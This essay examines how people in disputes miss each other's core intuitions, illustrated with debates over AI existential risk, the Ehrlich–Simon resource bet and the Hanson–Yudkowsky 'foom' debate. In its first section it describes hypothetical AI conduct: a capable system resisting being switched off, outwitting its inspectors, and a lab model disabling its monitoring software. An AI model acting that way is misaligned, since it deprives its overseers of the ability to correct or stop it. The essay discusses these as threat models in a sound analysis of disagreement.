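# Identifying opponents' core intuitions in disagreements about AI risk and other contested futures

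## What a core intuition is and how opponents come to miss it

People disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned side holds that companies may build systems far more capable than any person before anyone knows how to give them reliable aims, and that people could then lose control for good. Some on this side expect a sudden takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps build a better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both put the odds of disaster above 95 percent. Sceptics hold that AI is a big deal in the way electricity and the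 internet were, that societies will adapt to it as they adapted to those, and that safety research and the right rules will keep its failures well short of extinction. Sigal Samuel set out both positions for Vox in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. Despite training in philosophy, Samuel found it hard to take both seriously at the same time, and compared them to the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit but never both at once.

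### Telling a core intuition from its neighbours

A core intuition is an assumption that someone finds obvious and rarely argues for, but that their conclusion depends on heavily. Opponents miss each other's core intuitions partly because these assumptions often never come up in the discussion.

Two invented colleagues, Colin and Ruth, disagree about whether people will keep control of very capable AI. Colin expects they will, and his view rests on the intuition that engineers make a machine safe by running it, watching it fail and fixing what broke. Ruth expects they won't, and her view rests on the intuition that a much cleverer party gets its way against a slower one, so the slower party may never get a second attempt. Neither would think to defend these intuitions, and each would be a little surprised to be asked.

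When Ruth does ask, Colin gives an argument. He says that early boilers exploded and early airliners crashed, but investigators studied the wreckage and both machines became safe, and AI will go the same way. Ruth can attack any step. She might say that an AI, unlike a boiler, could try to outwit its inspectors. But Colin had the intuition before the argument, so if the argument fails he may look for another one.

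A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would substantially change their conclusion or the probability they give it. Colin might say that he would side with Ruth if he came to believe that nobody could reverse the first serious loss of control. That claim is a crux for him, but he feels quite unsure about it, so it is not a core intuition, which never feels unsure. A core intuition can also fail to be a crux. If Colin also thinks that no firm will ever hand real authority to a machine, he could lose his faith in trial and repair and still expect people to stay in charge.

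A prior probability is how likely someone thinks a claim is before looking at a given piece of evidence. Intuitions influence the prior, but they also shape how a person interprets the evidence afterwards. Suppose Ruth and Colin both think there is a 10 percent chance that people will eventually lose control of AI, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then, in a laboratory test, an AI model switches off the software that monitors it. By Bayes' rule, each of them multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the incident if control will eventually fail divided by its probability if control won't fail. Ruth thinks the incident is ten times as likely if control will fail, so her odds become 10 to 9, or about 53 percent. Colin thinks new machines misbehave in testing regardless of how they behave later, so his ratio is 1 and he stays at 10 percent.

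Values concern what matters rather than what will happen. Ruth and Colin could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether faster medical progress is worth a 1 percent chance of extinction. In practice, most of the dispute seems to be about other things. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments that leading proponents and critics of AI made on Lex Fridman's podcast about extinction, jobs and human relationships. The main differences were about causes, forecasts, and what intelligence and control are, more than about morals. An earlier adversarial collaboration (a project in which opponents agree on how to describe each other's views and on what evidence would change their minds) suggested the same. But the podcast analysis covers only reasoning that speakers voiced, so it is better evidence of what the two sides say they disagree about than of their unstated assumptions.

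Finally, a worldview is a set of assumptions, vocabulary and standards of evidence that support one another. Colin's trust in trial and repair is part of a worldview if he also tends to prefer track records to theory and to call failures "incidents". Samuel includes values in the set, and warns that an outsider who takes in the whole story at once can easily miss a single faulty part. The core intuition is often that part, or a sound part that the outsider wrongly thinks is faulty.

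The nearest existing idea is what the blogger Scott Alexander calls "high-level generators of disagreement", the top level of his classification of arguments in Slate Star Codex's *Varieties Of Argumentative Experience* (2018). These are the vague reasons people still disagree once everyone understands the question and agrees on the evidence. One example is the feeling that a population with guns is free and a population without them has to hope for kind treatment. Alexander suspects that such feelings start most disputes, that many of the specific points are later justifications, and that almost nobody can resolve them even in principle. The last claim is too pessimistic for core intuitions in general, because some of them are factual claims. For example, whether people get a second attempt against a much cleverer system has an answer, even if nobody can check it yet.

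### Inferential distance

*Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (Yudkowsky, 2007) offers one explanation of why people leave out what matters most. Inferential distance is the number of concepts and steps a listener lacks between what they already accept and the speaker's claim. Yudkowsky argues that speakers and listeners both behave as if this number were always about one.

Yudkowsky offers an evolutionary explanation. Humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, where everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to say where it was, but never had to explain what an oasis is or why water is good to drink. In such a band, a person who made a claim with no obvious support was a liar or a fool, and so was a person who failed to see something obvious. He argues that people still judge each other this way, even though a specialist's conclusion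 may now be a hundred steps of reasoning from common knowledge. This is conjecture, since he cites no evidence about how much the members of such bands differed in what they knew, but the practical point would stand even if the story were false.

His example is a biologist who defends evolution by calling it the simplest explanation. A physicist will accept that as a strong reason, having learned from the history of physics how much simplicity counts. Someone without that training finds the remark mildly interesting, sees the biologist treat it as decisive, and concludes that he is arrogant. The biologist thinks he has given a decisive reason, so he concludes that non-scientists are idiots. He can't fix this by telling his audience that they lack the background, because that only sounds condescending.

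The same thing happens to Ruth. She believes that companies train AI systems on masses of data instead of writing out their behaviour, so nobody directly chooses what a system ends up aiming at. Training can therefore leave a system with an aim that matches the intended one in every test but differs from it elsewhere. Since almost any aim is easier to reach if the system keeps running, she concludes that a capable enough system will resist people who try to switch it off. Over lunch she states only this conclusion. Colin doesn't know her reasons, so he guesses at them from a film about a computer that is afraid to die, and he answers that software has no survival instinct. He may well be right, but none of her reasoning assumes that it has one. To Ruth, he seems to have dismissed something that obviously follows.

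Colin has his own chain of reasoning. Ability in a laboratory is different from power in the world. AI gains power only as banks, hospitals and ministries hand decisions over to it, and they do that slowly. Slow adoption gives people time to notice failures while they are still small. He concludes that even very capable AI will not end in catastrophe. If he states only this conclusion, Ruth thinks he hasn't grasped what "very capable" means, and she explains it to him again.

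There is good evidence that speakers overestimate how much their listeners understand. Elizabeth Newton, a psychology graduate student at Stanford, ran the best-known demonstration in 1990. She had some people tap out the rhythm of a familiar song, such as Happy Birthday, while others tried to name it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Having the Courage to Explain Research in Plain Language* (2023), quoting an account from the Harvard Business Review, reports that listeners named three of 120 songs, or 2.5 percent, and the University of Arizona gives the same count. The tappers had predicted a success rate of about 50 percent. Listeners heard only knocks on a table, without the melody that the tappers had in their heads. Newton never published the study, so most readers get its figures second-hand, and a missing melody is only an analogy for a missing premise.

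Later experiments with speech found the same error, though a smaller one. In one that Yudkowsky describes in *Illusion of Transparency*, speakers thought listeners had understood them in 72 percent of cases, but listeners had understood in only 61 percent. People who overheard the speakers and also knew the intended meaning expected 56 percent. Knowing the meaning therefore can't fully explain the error, and trying to convey it seems to matter too.

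*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) reports a preregistered experiment that also measured whether listeners believed they had understood. In 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, sitting back to back, one person said an ambiguous phrase such as "What have you been up to?" and tried to convey one of four meanings. Listeners picked the right meaning 44 percent of the time, while guessing would give 25 percent. Speakers believed they had succeeded 70 percent of the time, and listeners believed they had understood 85 percent of the time. In 61 percent of the rounds, both people thought the listener had understood, and in about half of those rounds both were wrong. American listeners who knew no Chinese heard recordings of the same phrases, scored 35 percent, and thought they had scored 65 percent.

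If this carries over to arguments, neither Ruth nor Colin will feel that anything has gone wrong at lunch. How far it carries over is uncertain, because the pairs could not answer each other, while people in conversation can ask what the other person meant. The result fits essays, posts and lectures better than live debate.

### Omission, misattribution and substitution

Opponents miss each other's core intuitions in three different ways, and the remedy depends on which it is.

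*Omission* occurs when a side never states its own intuition. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* faults Yudkowsky and Soares's book for relying on parables and analogies, and says that the two "do not cleanly lay out their premises". A defender could reply that a parable is a reasonable way to convey an assumption that sounds empty when stated directly, but a critic who has to infer a premise from a story may infer the wrong one. Sceptics leave their intuitions unstated just as easily, since "we'll fix problems as they come up" feels to many of them like common sense that needs no defence. Some do state their starting point. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) says he looks at what systems can technically do and how people actually use them, and sets aside how people imagine using them one day.

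In *misattribution*, an opponent credits the other side with an intuition it doesn't hold. Salvaggio likens attending a conference on the threats of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) to attending a service of someone else's religion, and writes of an unshakable belief in imagined threats. That may be how the room felt to him, but Ruth would describe her starting point as an inference about machines that companies are openly trying to build. The concerned side misattributes too. A commenter under a post by Rob Bensinger on the forum LessWrong suggested that many people who dismiss AI risk haven't engaged much with the arguments, perhaps because the first ones they heard seemed false. The commenter meant this kindly and wanted to learn from such people, but the suggestion attributes Colin's view to a lack of engagement, when he has heard the arguments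 and disagrees about how machines become safe.

When people misjudge their opponents' views, they probably tend to exaggerate how much the two sides differ. Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995), in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, compared how partisans saw two issues, abortion and a racially charged incident at Howard Beach, with how each side thought the other saw them. They found many real differences, but cases where people overestimated the difference were far more common.

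*Substitution* is harder to catch because the opponent repeats the right words but interprets them using different assumptions. A reader of the economics site Econlib complained in 2011 about opponents who quietly replace an argument's premises with their own and then mock the resulting nonsense. Substitution can also happen without mockery. Colin can repeat in good faith that a superintelligence would outplan humanity, while picturing a brilliant adviser that sits in an office and waits for questions. Ruth hears her own sentence repeated and agrees that he has understood her.

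Substitution can also hide agreement. Another commenter under Bensinger's post recalled arguing for over an hour with a religious acquaintance about compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if their choices are determined in advance. At the end, the acquaintance said the view had to be right in some sense, because humans have free will and God already knows the future. The acquaintance had been objecting only to a way of phrasing it that seemed dangerously misleading.

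Asking a direct question will often fix an omission, and people can correct a misattribution of their view when they hear it. With substitution, neither side has a reason to ask or correct anything until one draws a conclusion that the other finds bizarre.

### Passing for the other side, or improving on it

In a post for Econlib (2011), the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test as a way to measure whether someone understands an opposing view. In a Turing Test, a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. To pass the ideological version, a person must state an opposing view so well that its holders cannot tell the person is an outsider. Caplan was answering the economist Paul Krugman, who had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot explain what liberals think. Caplan proposed to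 settle the matter in a chat room. He would join five liberals with doctorates in social science, and liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan added that a fair test has to compare like with like, so scholars should be compared with scholars, preferably in the same field.

Researchers have since run experiments of this kind, but the idea has limits that are clear without data. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that the result depends on the judges, since a liberal posing as a conservative will fool other liberals more easily than conservatives. Another thought that an impostor would sound unconvinced. The test can also miss core intuitions, because the judges compare a performance with the way their own side talks. If their side habitually leaves its core intuition out, an impostor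 can leave it out too and still pass. The test is therefore better at catching misattribution than omission, and it catches substitution only if the judges ask questions that the impostor hasn't rehearsed.

A steelman, the opposite of a straw man, is the strongest version of an opposing view that a critic can build, whether or not its holders would accept it. Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argues that steelmanning often does harm as a general habit, despite its reputation as a courtesy. A critic who replaces a person's belief with a better one has stopped trying to find out what the person believes. This makes it harder to notice the person's mistakes and understand their actions. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes about AI, as saying that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual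 views".

Ruth, for example, wants to be fair to Colin, but she finds his faith in trial and repair so implausible for AI that she looks for a more respectable view to attribute to him. She settles on the claim that progress in AI will stall before systems become dangerous. She states that claim well and rebuts it carefully, but Colin never held it. Ruth judged which version of his view was strongest by her own sense of what is plausible, so her core intuition determined the view she attributed to him. Bensinger expects this kind of steelmanning to do the most damage to views that rest on unfamiliar background assumptions.

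The best reply came from Zack M. Davis in January 2024, in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*. Davis argues that the Ideological Turing Test measures how well one person can model another's beliefs, whereas people who argue usually want to know about the world. He admits that he couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and doesn't think he should spend time learning to. He also doesn't want his critics to have to pass as him before they tell him about an error. If a criticism is faulty but a repaired version would expose a real weakness in his ideas, he wants to repair it and learn something, much as a programmer accepts a colleague's suggestion with changes. Davis grants that some people make an argument worse while believing they are improving it, and that asking them to restate the original is then the right response, but he thinks that needing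 to ask is a sign that the conversation is going badly.

Davis and Bensinger are largely answering different questions. Davis is right that the best available argument matters more than whose it is when the question is whether AI is dangerous, but Bensinger is right that improving Colin's argument won't help anyone learn what Colin believes. They also come close to agreeing on the practice of openly offering an opponent a steelman. Yudkowsky, whom Bensinger quotes in support, allows this when the critic presents the steelman as the nearest thing that makes sense on the critic's own assumptions. A defender of steelmanning in the comments on Bensinger's post values it for much the same reason, because people offered a rewording either accept it or say they meant the original. Ruth could have asked Colin whether he expected progress to stall. He would have said no, and with one more question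 she would have heard about boilers.

Long written records of disputes can show how able people come to miss each other's core intuitions even when they have time and, often, goodwill. The records also give some idea of what audiences concluded. A reader who watches two people talk past each other may wrongly decide that one of them is a fool or that the question is empty. It is less clear whether opponents must state their core intuitions before they can settle anything. Two people can bet on a measurable outcome without stating them. In a deep disagreement, where the parties lack shared basic assumptions or shared standards of evidence, they might state their intuitions perfectly and still disagree as much as before.

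## The bet between Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon on resource scarcity

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon made a bet, based on the price of metals, about whether the world was running short of resources. Ehrlich had become famous with *The Population Bomb* (1968), which argued that the human population was outgrowing its food and other resources. Simon thought that more people would make everyone better off in the long run.

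### The terms and the outcome

Simon issued his challenge in the journal Social Science Quarterly, where, according to the Independent Institute, he asked how often a prophet has to be wrong before people stop believing in him. Ehrlich had once said that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon offered to bet $10,000 on a more modest claim, that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run if governments did not control their prices. His opponent could pick the material and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich accepted with two physicists, John Harte and John Holdren. Econlib quotes Ehrlich's explanation that the lure of easy money "can be irresistible".

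The three chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980, for a total of $1,000. Ten years later the two sides would price the same quantities again and adjust for inflation. Simon would pay the difference if the metals had become more expensive, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they had become cheaper.

During those ten years the world's population grew by more than 800 million, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 percent, copper by around 20 percent, and nickel and chromium only slightly, according to yearly averages in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). The metals cost about $1,000 in 1990, much as they had in 1980, but consumer prices had risen by nearly 60 percent, so a basket that kept pace with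 inflation would have cost almost $1,600. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a cheque for the difference, $576.07 in 1990 dollars. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight*, give the real fall as 36 percent. The cheque could be misread as a fall of 57.6 percent if it is compared with the original $1,000 instead of the inflation-adjusted cost.

### What each man took for granted

Ehrlich's core intuition was that a growing population runs into biological limits that do not grow with it. He told Johnny Carson on The Tonight Show (rebroadcast by WFDD) that the "very delicate life support systems of the planet", which supply people with food and oxygen and dispose of their waste, were severely threatened. *Betting the Future of the Planet* (Sabin 2013) quotes a 1994 essay in which he declared that the 5.5 billion people then alive had clearly exceeded what the Earth could sustain. He and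 his co-authors put the best population size at 1.5 to 2 billion.

Simon liked to quote the nineteenth-century economist Henry George, who remarked that hawks and people both eat chickens, but more hawks mean fewer chickens, while more people mean more chickens. In *Resources and Population* (1996), Simon explained how this works for raw materials. More people with more money push prices up. When prices are high, people look for new supplies and substitutes. Most of them fail, but a few succeed, and what they find leaves everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened. Simon argued at length that this had been the pattern for two centuries, but he mostly took for granted that the search would keep succeeding.

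Ehrlich said that Simon believed humanity would never run out of anything. Simon would probably have accepted that, since in a chapter title of *The Ultimate Resource II* he asks whether the supply of natural resources can really be infinite and answers "Yes!" But he would not have accepted Ehrlich's explanation for his belief. In a passage that Simon quotes, Ehrlich likens economists' ideas about limits to the belief that Jack Frost makes the patterns on cold windows. That treats the economists as ignorant of science, but Simon had considered the physical objections. He argued, for example, that the second law of thermodynamics sets no practical limit while the sun keeps supplying energy, an argument that a physicist may find glib but that does address the objection.

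Simon described Ehrlich's side as holding a common-sense theory of fixed physical limits, in which there is only so much copper and each ton used leaves less. Ehrlich would have agreed that there are limits, but he would not have chosen copper as the example. In *Betrayal of Science and Reason* (1996), he and his wife Anne wrote that the five metals were not critical indicators and that he and his colleagues had said so at the time. They were more worried about soils, forests, groundwater and the diversity of species, which can renew themselves, but only so fast and only if people leave enough of them intact. Simon therefore got part of Ehrlich's view wrong, but Ehrlich had encouraged this mistake, since he had also expected minerals to become much more expensive and had called the bet easy money.

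### Why metal prices tested so little

Soils and wild species mostly have no market price, and damage to them doesn't necessarily affect the price of tin. A mining company that clears a forest to reach cheap ore adds to the harm Ehrlich feared and lowers the price of the metal.

Prices are an imperfect guide even to how scarce the metals are. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects that prices show a resource's scarcity relative to others, not its absolute scarcity. If every material became harder to obtain at the same rate, their relative prices would not change. Demand also affects prices. The Ehrlichs blamed their loss partly on a recession in the early 1980s, which slowed industry's demand for metal, and on oil prices, which were unusually high in 1980 and unusually low in 1990.

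Ten years was also too short to test either man's theory. Simon's original offer concerned the long run, and he expected temporary price rises because they prompt people to search for solutions. He could therefore have lost in 1990 even if his theory was right, and Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* says he always admitted that he could lose.

According to the Ehrlichs' book, Ehrlich and his colleagues accepted the bet because they did not want Simon to claim that environmental scientists wouldn't back their words with money. They also thought they had a good chance of winning, because all five metals had become more expensive between 1950 and 1975. These are sensible reasons to take a bet, but they have little to do with whether the bet measured what Ehrlich believed.

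### The same bet in other decades

Sabin points out that metal prices had mostly risen in the decade before 1980, which made it a good time to bet that they would fall. In *Luck or Skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) reran the bet from every possible starting year since 1900. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 percent of the 98 ten-year periods up to 2007, with an average gain of 10.5 percent across all of them. He would have won 59 percent of the 83 periods of 25 years, with an average gain of 13.8 percent. The decade he actually bet on was among the 15 worst for him.

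The 98 periods provide less evidence than 98 independent ones would, because neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years. Our World in Data instead used decades that don't overlap and scored each metal separately. By that method, each man would have won about half the time. Part of the difference probably comes from scoring the metals separately rather than as a basket. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, each man wins one of two separate bets, but a basket with $200 of each rises from $400 to $500, so Ehrlich wins. Large price swings therefore favour the buyer of a basket even when prices have no upward trend.

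Simon was lucky in his dates, but the reruns don't vindicate Ehrlich. If population growth steadily made metals scarcer, Ehrlich should have won far more than 60 percent of the periods, and he should have done better over longer periods, which he didn't. Simon has a similar problem, because he didn't win most of the 25-year periods, as he should have if prices fall in the long run.

Metal prices fluctuated around a fairly steady level for more than a century, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel. Hannah Ritchie, who wrote the analysis for Our World in Data, sides more with Simon for this reason. She seems right about metals, since new supplies and substitutes explain steady prices during such growth in production better than depletion does.

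The result still depends heavily on the end date. The asset manager Jeremy Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run from 1980 to 2011. But the economists Michael Cox and Richard Alm, whom Tupy cites, found the five metals 22.4 percent cheaper in 2015 than in 1980. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner imagines a bet made in 1900 and finds that Simon would have been clearly ahead for the first 99 years. By 2024 only copper and nickel were below their 1900 prices. Kirchner attributes this largely to Chinese demand in the 2000s and the war in Ukraine.

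Later bets on single commodities had mixed results. In 1996 Simon bet a forestry professor, David South, that timber would become cheaper over five years, but he paid in 1997 because he expected to lose. In 2005 the investment banker Matthew Simmons bet Simon's widow, Rita, and the journalist John Tierney that oil would average more than $200 a barrel in 2010, but it averaged $80.

### The second bet

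In May 1995 Simon wrote in the San Francisco Chronicle that every measure of material and environmental welfare had improved, and he challenged environmentalists to bet on any trend in "material human welfare". Three days later, as The Scientist's *Notebook* reported, Ehrlich and the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet him $1,000 on each of 15 trends that they expected to worsen over ten years. Their predictions included higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide in the air, fewer species, more deaths from AIDS, and less cropland and firewood per person.

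Simon refused, saying it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and his opponents wanted to bet on the weather or the state of the track. He preferred direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy and food supply. Ehrlich and Schneider would not switch because, in their view, Simon had declared that all trends were positive and was now backing out. Simon's own words gave each side some support, since his general claim had covered the environment but his offer to bet had covered only human welfare.

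In *Care to Wager Again*, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) worked out how a bet on Ehrlich and Schneider's 15 trends would have turned out. Bryan Caplan reports their results in *Truth Serum*, a post on Bet On It. By 2004, 11 trends had gone as Ehrlich and Schneider predicted, one had gone in Simon's favor, and three were too uncertain to call. With more recent data, the count was nine to three, partly because AIDS deaths rose and then fell steeply. Simon would have done just as well on his own list. For instance, life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004. Of the measures he had suggested, only skin cancer went against him.

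Simon would have seen some of the 15 trends as progress. Families burn less firewood as they become richer, and better harvests let each person live off less land. He and Ehrlich could have predicted the same fall in cropland per person and still disagreed about whether it was bad news.

By then the two sides had little goodwill left. Simon's 1996 article quoted Schneider as advising scientists to consider "stretching the truth" to win public support. After publication, Simon told the editor that the quotation was incorrect. Schneider replied in the newsletter of the American Physical Society (APS) that even the corrected quotation misrepresented him, because Simon had taken it out of context.

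### What the result changed

Neither man changed his mind. In 1996 Simon wrote that all past data had falsified the theory of impending scarcity. In 2011, long after he had paid Simon, Ehrlich said in an interview that humans were on track to "destroy their life support systems". The two had agreed on the question and the measure in advance, and the result was clear, but neither man's view depended on the prices of five metals in 1990.

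Many onlookers drew a much larger conclusion from the bet. Kiel and colleagues found the story in most environmental economics textbooks and say some people treat it as proof that scarcity isn't an important problem. Sabin describes conservative commentators who cite it against warnings about climate change, although metal prices have no bearing on how carbon dioxide warms the planet. Some of Ehrlich's admirers, on the other hand, understated his loss. The Rewilding Institute's *#60 Around the Campfire with Uncle Dave; The Great Ehrlich-Simon Bet Myth* says that two of the metals rose in price and that Ehrlich's side lost only $200. This account leaves out inflation and treats each metal as a fixed $200 stake.

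Caplan would object that the bet was still informative, because both men accepted the measure beforehand and neither could fairly disown it later. He adds that the prospect of betting made Ehrlich more careful. The 15 predictions of 1995 were mild and specific, unlike Ehrlich's earlier prediction of the end of England. Sabin, who criticises both men, also thinks Simon's win showed that scarcity raises prices and so encourages the investment that ends it.

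How much an onlooker should have learned from the bet depends on the question they had in mind. Suppose that in 1980 someone gave even odds that the world was running short of metals, and thought real prices had a 20 percent chance of falling over the decade if there was a shortage and a 50 percent chance if there wasn't. The fall in prices should have raised their confidence that there was no shortage from 50 to about 71 percent. If they then learned that prices had been unusually high in 1980, they might revise those chances to 40 and 60 percent, which would lower their confidence to 60 percent. Someone worried about topsoil, however, had almost no reason to change their mind.

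## Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky on a sudden takeoff, 2008 to 2024

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for about a month about how AI would overtake human ability. They did so on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. Each repeatedly tried to put the other's argument into words, whereas Ehrlich and Simon had made little effort to describe each other's reasoning fairly. But unlike Ehrlich and Simon, who had agreed on a measure, they never settled on a test. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, the two men's comments on them and some later material in more than 700 pages.

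### One project or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that it would matter enormously, and that some people should already be working on making it safe. They differed mildly about its form. Hanson expected emulations, which are copies of scanned human brains running on computers, while Yudkowsky expected programs that people had designed.

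Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about "foom", their term for a single AI improving itself from weak to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or even hours. Hanson put the chance that one hand-written AI would make such a jump without warning at under 1 percent, and he believed Yudkowsky put it at over 10 percent.

Hanson thought the world economy, which then doubled about every 16 years, might one day double every month or even every week. Doubling every month would make it about 4,000 times larger within a year. Yudkowsky noted that most critics of his scenario objected to its speed, while Hanson objected to the idea that one project could leave everyone else behind.

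### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Hanson started from the history of growth, which he argued had been roughly steady for very long periods, apart from a few jumps to a faster rate. He counted perhaps four jumps, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If that pattern continued, another jump would be well overdue within a century.

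The dispute centered on who gained from these jumps. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry left room for many competitors. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaks. People could see what worked for others and copy it, and shared standards made copying easier.

Hanson opened the debate with *Fund UberTool?*, about an imaginary company that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later the team had lost most of its funding and dispersed, and its tools had never made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that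 most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community.

In a 2010 post that the book includes, Hanson compared minds to cities. Nobody worries that a genius will discover a theory of cities, build a vastly better New York and use the profits to conquer the world. Hanson thought that minds, like cities, work well because many details are right. His core intuition was that ability is mostly a store of useful details from many contributors, so a project that works alone will fall behind.

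Hanson's second core intuition was about method. He thought it was far too easy to invent theories that make sense of the past, so a theory should prove useful on familiar questions before anyone applies it to remote ones. Economists had tested their ideas about growth for decades, while Yudkowsky's ideas were largely his own.

### Why Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull ahead

Yudkowsky started from optimisation, by which he meant the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's parts would almost never produce another vehicle, so anything that reliably produces cars must be a powerful optimiser. Natural selection and human beings are both optimisers in this sense.

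In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky argued that natural selection and human brains had barely changed as optimisers while they worked. Natural selection produced better animals, but the animals did not redesign natural selection, apart from rare events such as the invention of sex. Scientists build on earlier discoveries, but with much the same brains as the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite its own code would break this pattern, because its improvements would also make it better at improving itself.

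He compared the difference to that between spending the income from a bond and reinvesting it. Someone who spends the income receives the same amount every year, so the total grows as m × t, where t is time and m is the yearly payment. Someone who uses the income to buy more bonds gets exponential growth, e^(mt).

Computing power was already growing exponentially with human researchers, so Yudkowsky expected it to grow even faster once computers did the research. Suppose that computers double in speed with every 18 months of research, and that the researchers are emulated minds running on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half, so the entire infinite series takes three years. Yudkowsky wrote a continuous version as dy/dt = e^y. Its solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite at the finite time C, but he expected growth to follow the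 curve only for as long as the ordinary trend would have lasted.

Feedback can also die out. Yudkowsky's example was a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons release more neutrons. If each neutron leads to 1.0006 others on average, 1,000 neutrons become about 400,000 after 10,000 rounds, but if the average is 0.9994, only two or three are left. He thought self-improvement would either die out or run away, because a smooth, gradual rise would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

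Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking a takeoff would not fizzle out was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of our DNA, and their brains have similar anatomy and about a quarter of the volume, but four chimpanzees together can't do the work of one person. He argued that natural selection produced this difference in a few million years by blind search, so better designs cannot have been getting much harder to find. He also saw no reason to think the search had ended near a limit, since human neurons fire perhaps 200 times a second and an ordinary processor in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. His core intuition was that a modest change in how a mind works can outweigh everything that earlier minds have accumulated.

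He also expected that one AI's improvements would not spread to other AIs. AI projects in 2008 had so little in common that one system could hardly use what another had learned. He thought that even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts of an apple and end up thinking in different languages.

Yudkowsky was confident enough to write that he would be "downright indignant" if minds running a million times faster than human engineers made slower progress than the engineers had. When he asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth jumps stopped, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

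### How each described the other

Both men knew Aumann's theorem that ideally rational people with the same starting assumptions cannot knowingly keep disagreeing. Yudkowsky suspected that he and Hanson still disagreed because of intuitions that were hard to put into words.

Hanson and Yudkowsky looked for the intuitions behind their disagreement in incompatible ways. Yudkowsky wanted to cover a long inferential distance by going through the history of life in order and settling each point before the next. Hanson wanted the main claim first, so that he could ignore any premise that made no difference to it. After several posts about early replicators and the evolution of sex, he couldn't see where Yudkowsky was heading, and said they could hardly debate further until Yudkowsky made his key argument.

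Hanson had already written out Yudkowsky's argument in *AI Go Foom* and asked whether his summary was close enough. In his version, a machine can change more of itself than a brain can, so its intelligence grows faster, and whatever grows faster eventually wins. Yudkowsky replied with a hurried comment about fitting curves to the history of optimisation, and later called Hanson's summary one possible path among several, though a major one.

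On 10 December Hanson tried again in *What Core Argument?* He now understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that someone might soon design an AI that would grow in about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. Hanson thought this would require its capability to grow by more than twenty factors of ten. He found little support for the claim beyond a growth calculation that ignored diminishing returns and a story about chimpanzee brains that he had "yet to comprehend". Much of the rest struck him as awe at the size of the universe.

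Yudkowsky corrected Hanson in the comments. The next day he posted *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions without the reasons for them. It was formally a reply to a different Hanson post, but it covers many of the same points.

The two posts differ on speed. Yudkowsky thought an AI might take off within a week, but he wrote that his argument would work just as well if it took two years. He also expected people to spend some years bringing the AI to the critical point, after which it would improve by two to six factors of ten before it developed advanced nanotechnology. Part of the gap between his numbers and Hanson's arose because they were measuring different things. Hanson meant total capacity to get things done, something like economic output, while Yudkowsky seems to have meant improvement in the AI's own thinking. Hanson assumed the AI would start far below one person, and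 there are roughly ten factors of ten between one person and the whole human population.

Hanson had also taken Yudkowsky to be saying that mind design never runs into diminishing returns. Yudkowsky claimed only that it had not yet done so at the human level, and that people's obvious mental flaws left room for improvement beyond it. Hanson rejected this narrower claim too, replying that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. This is a strong objection, because obvious flaws show only that improvements exist, while a sudden takeoff requires improvements that are easy to find.

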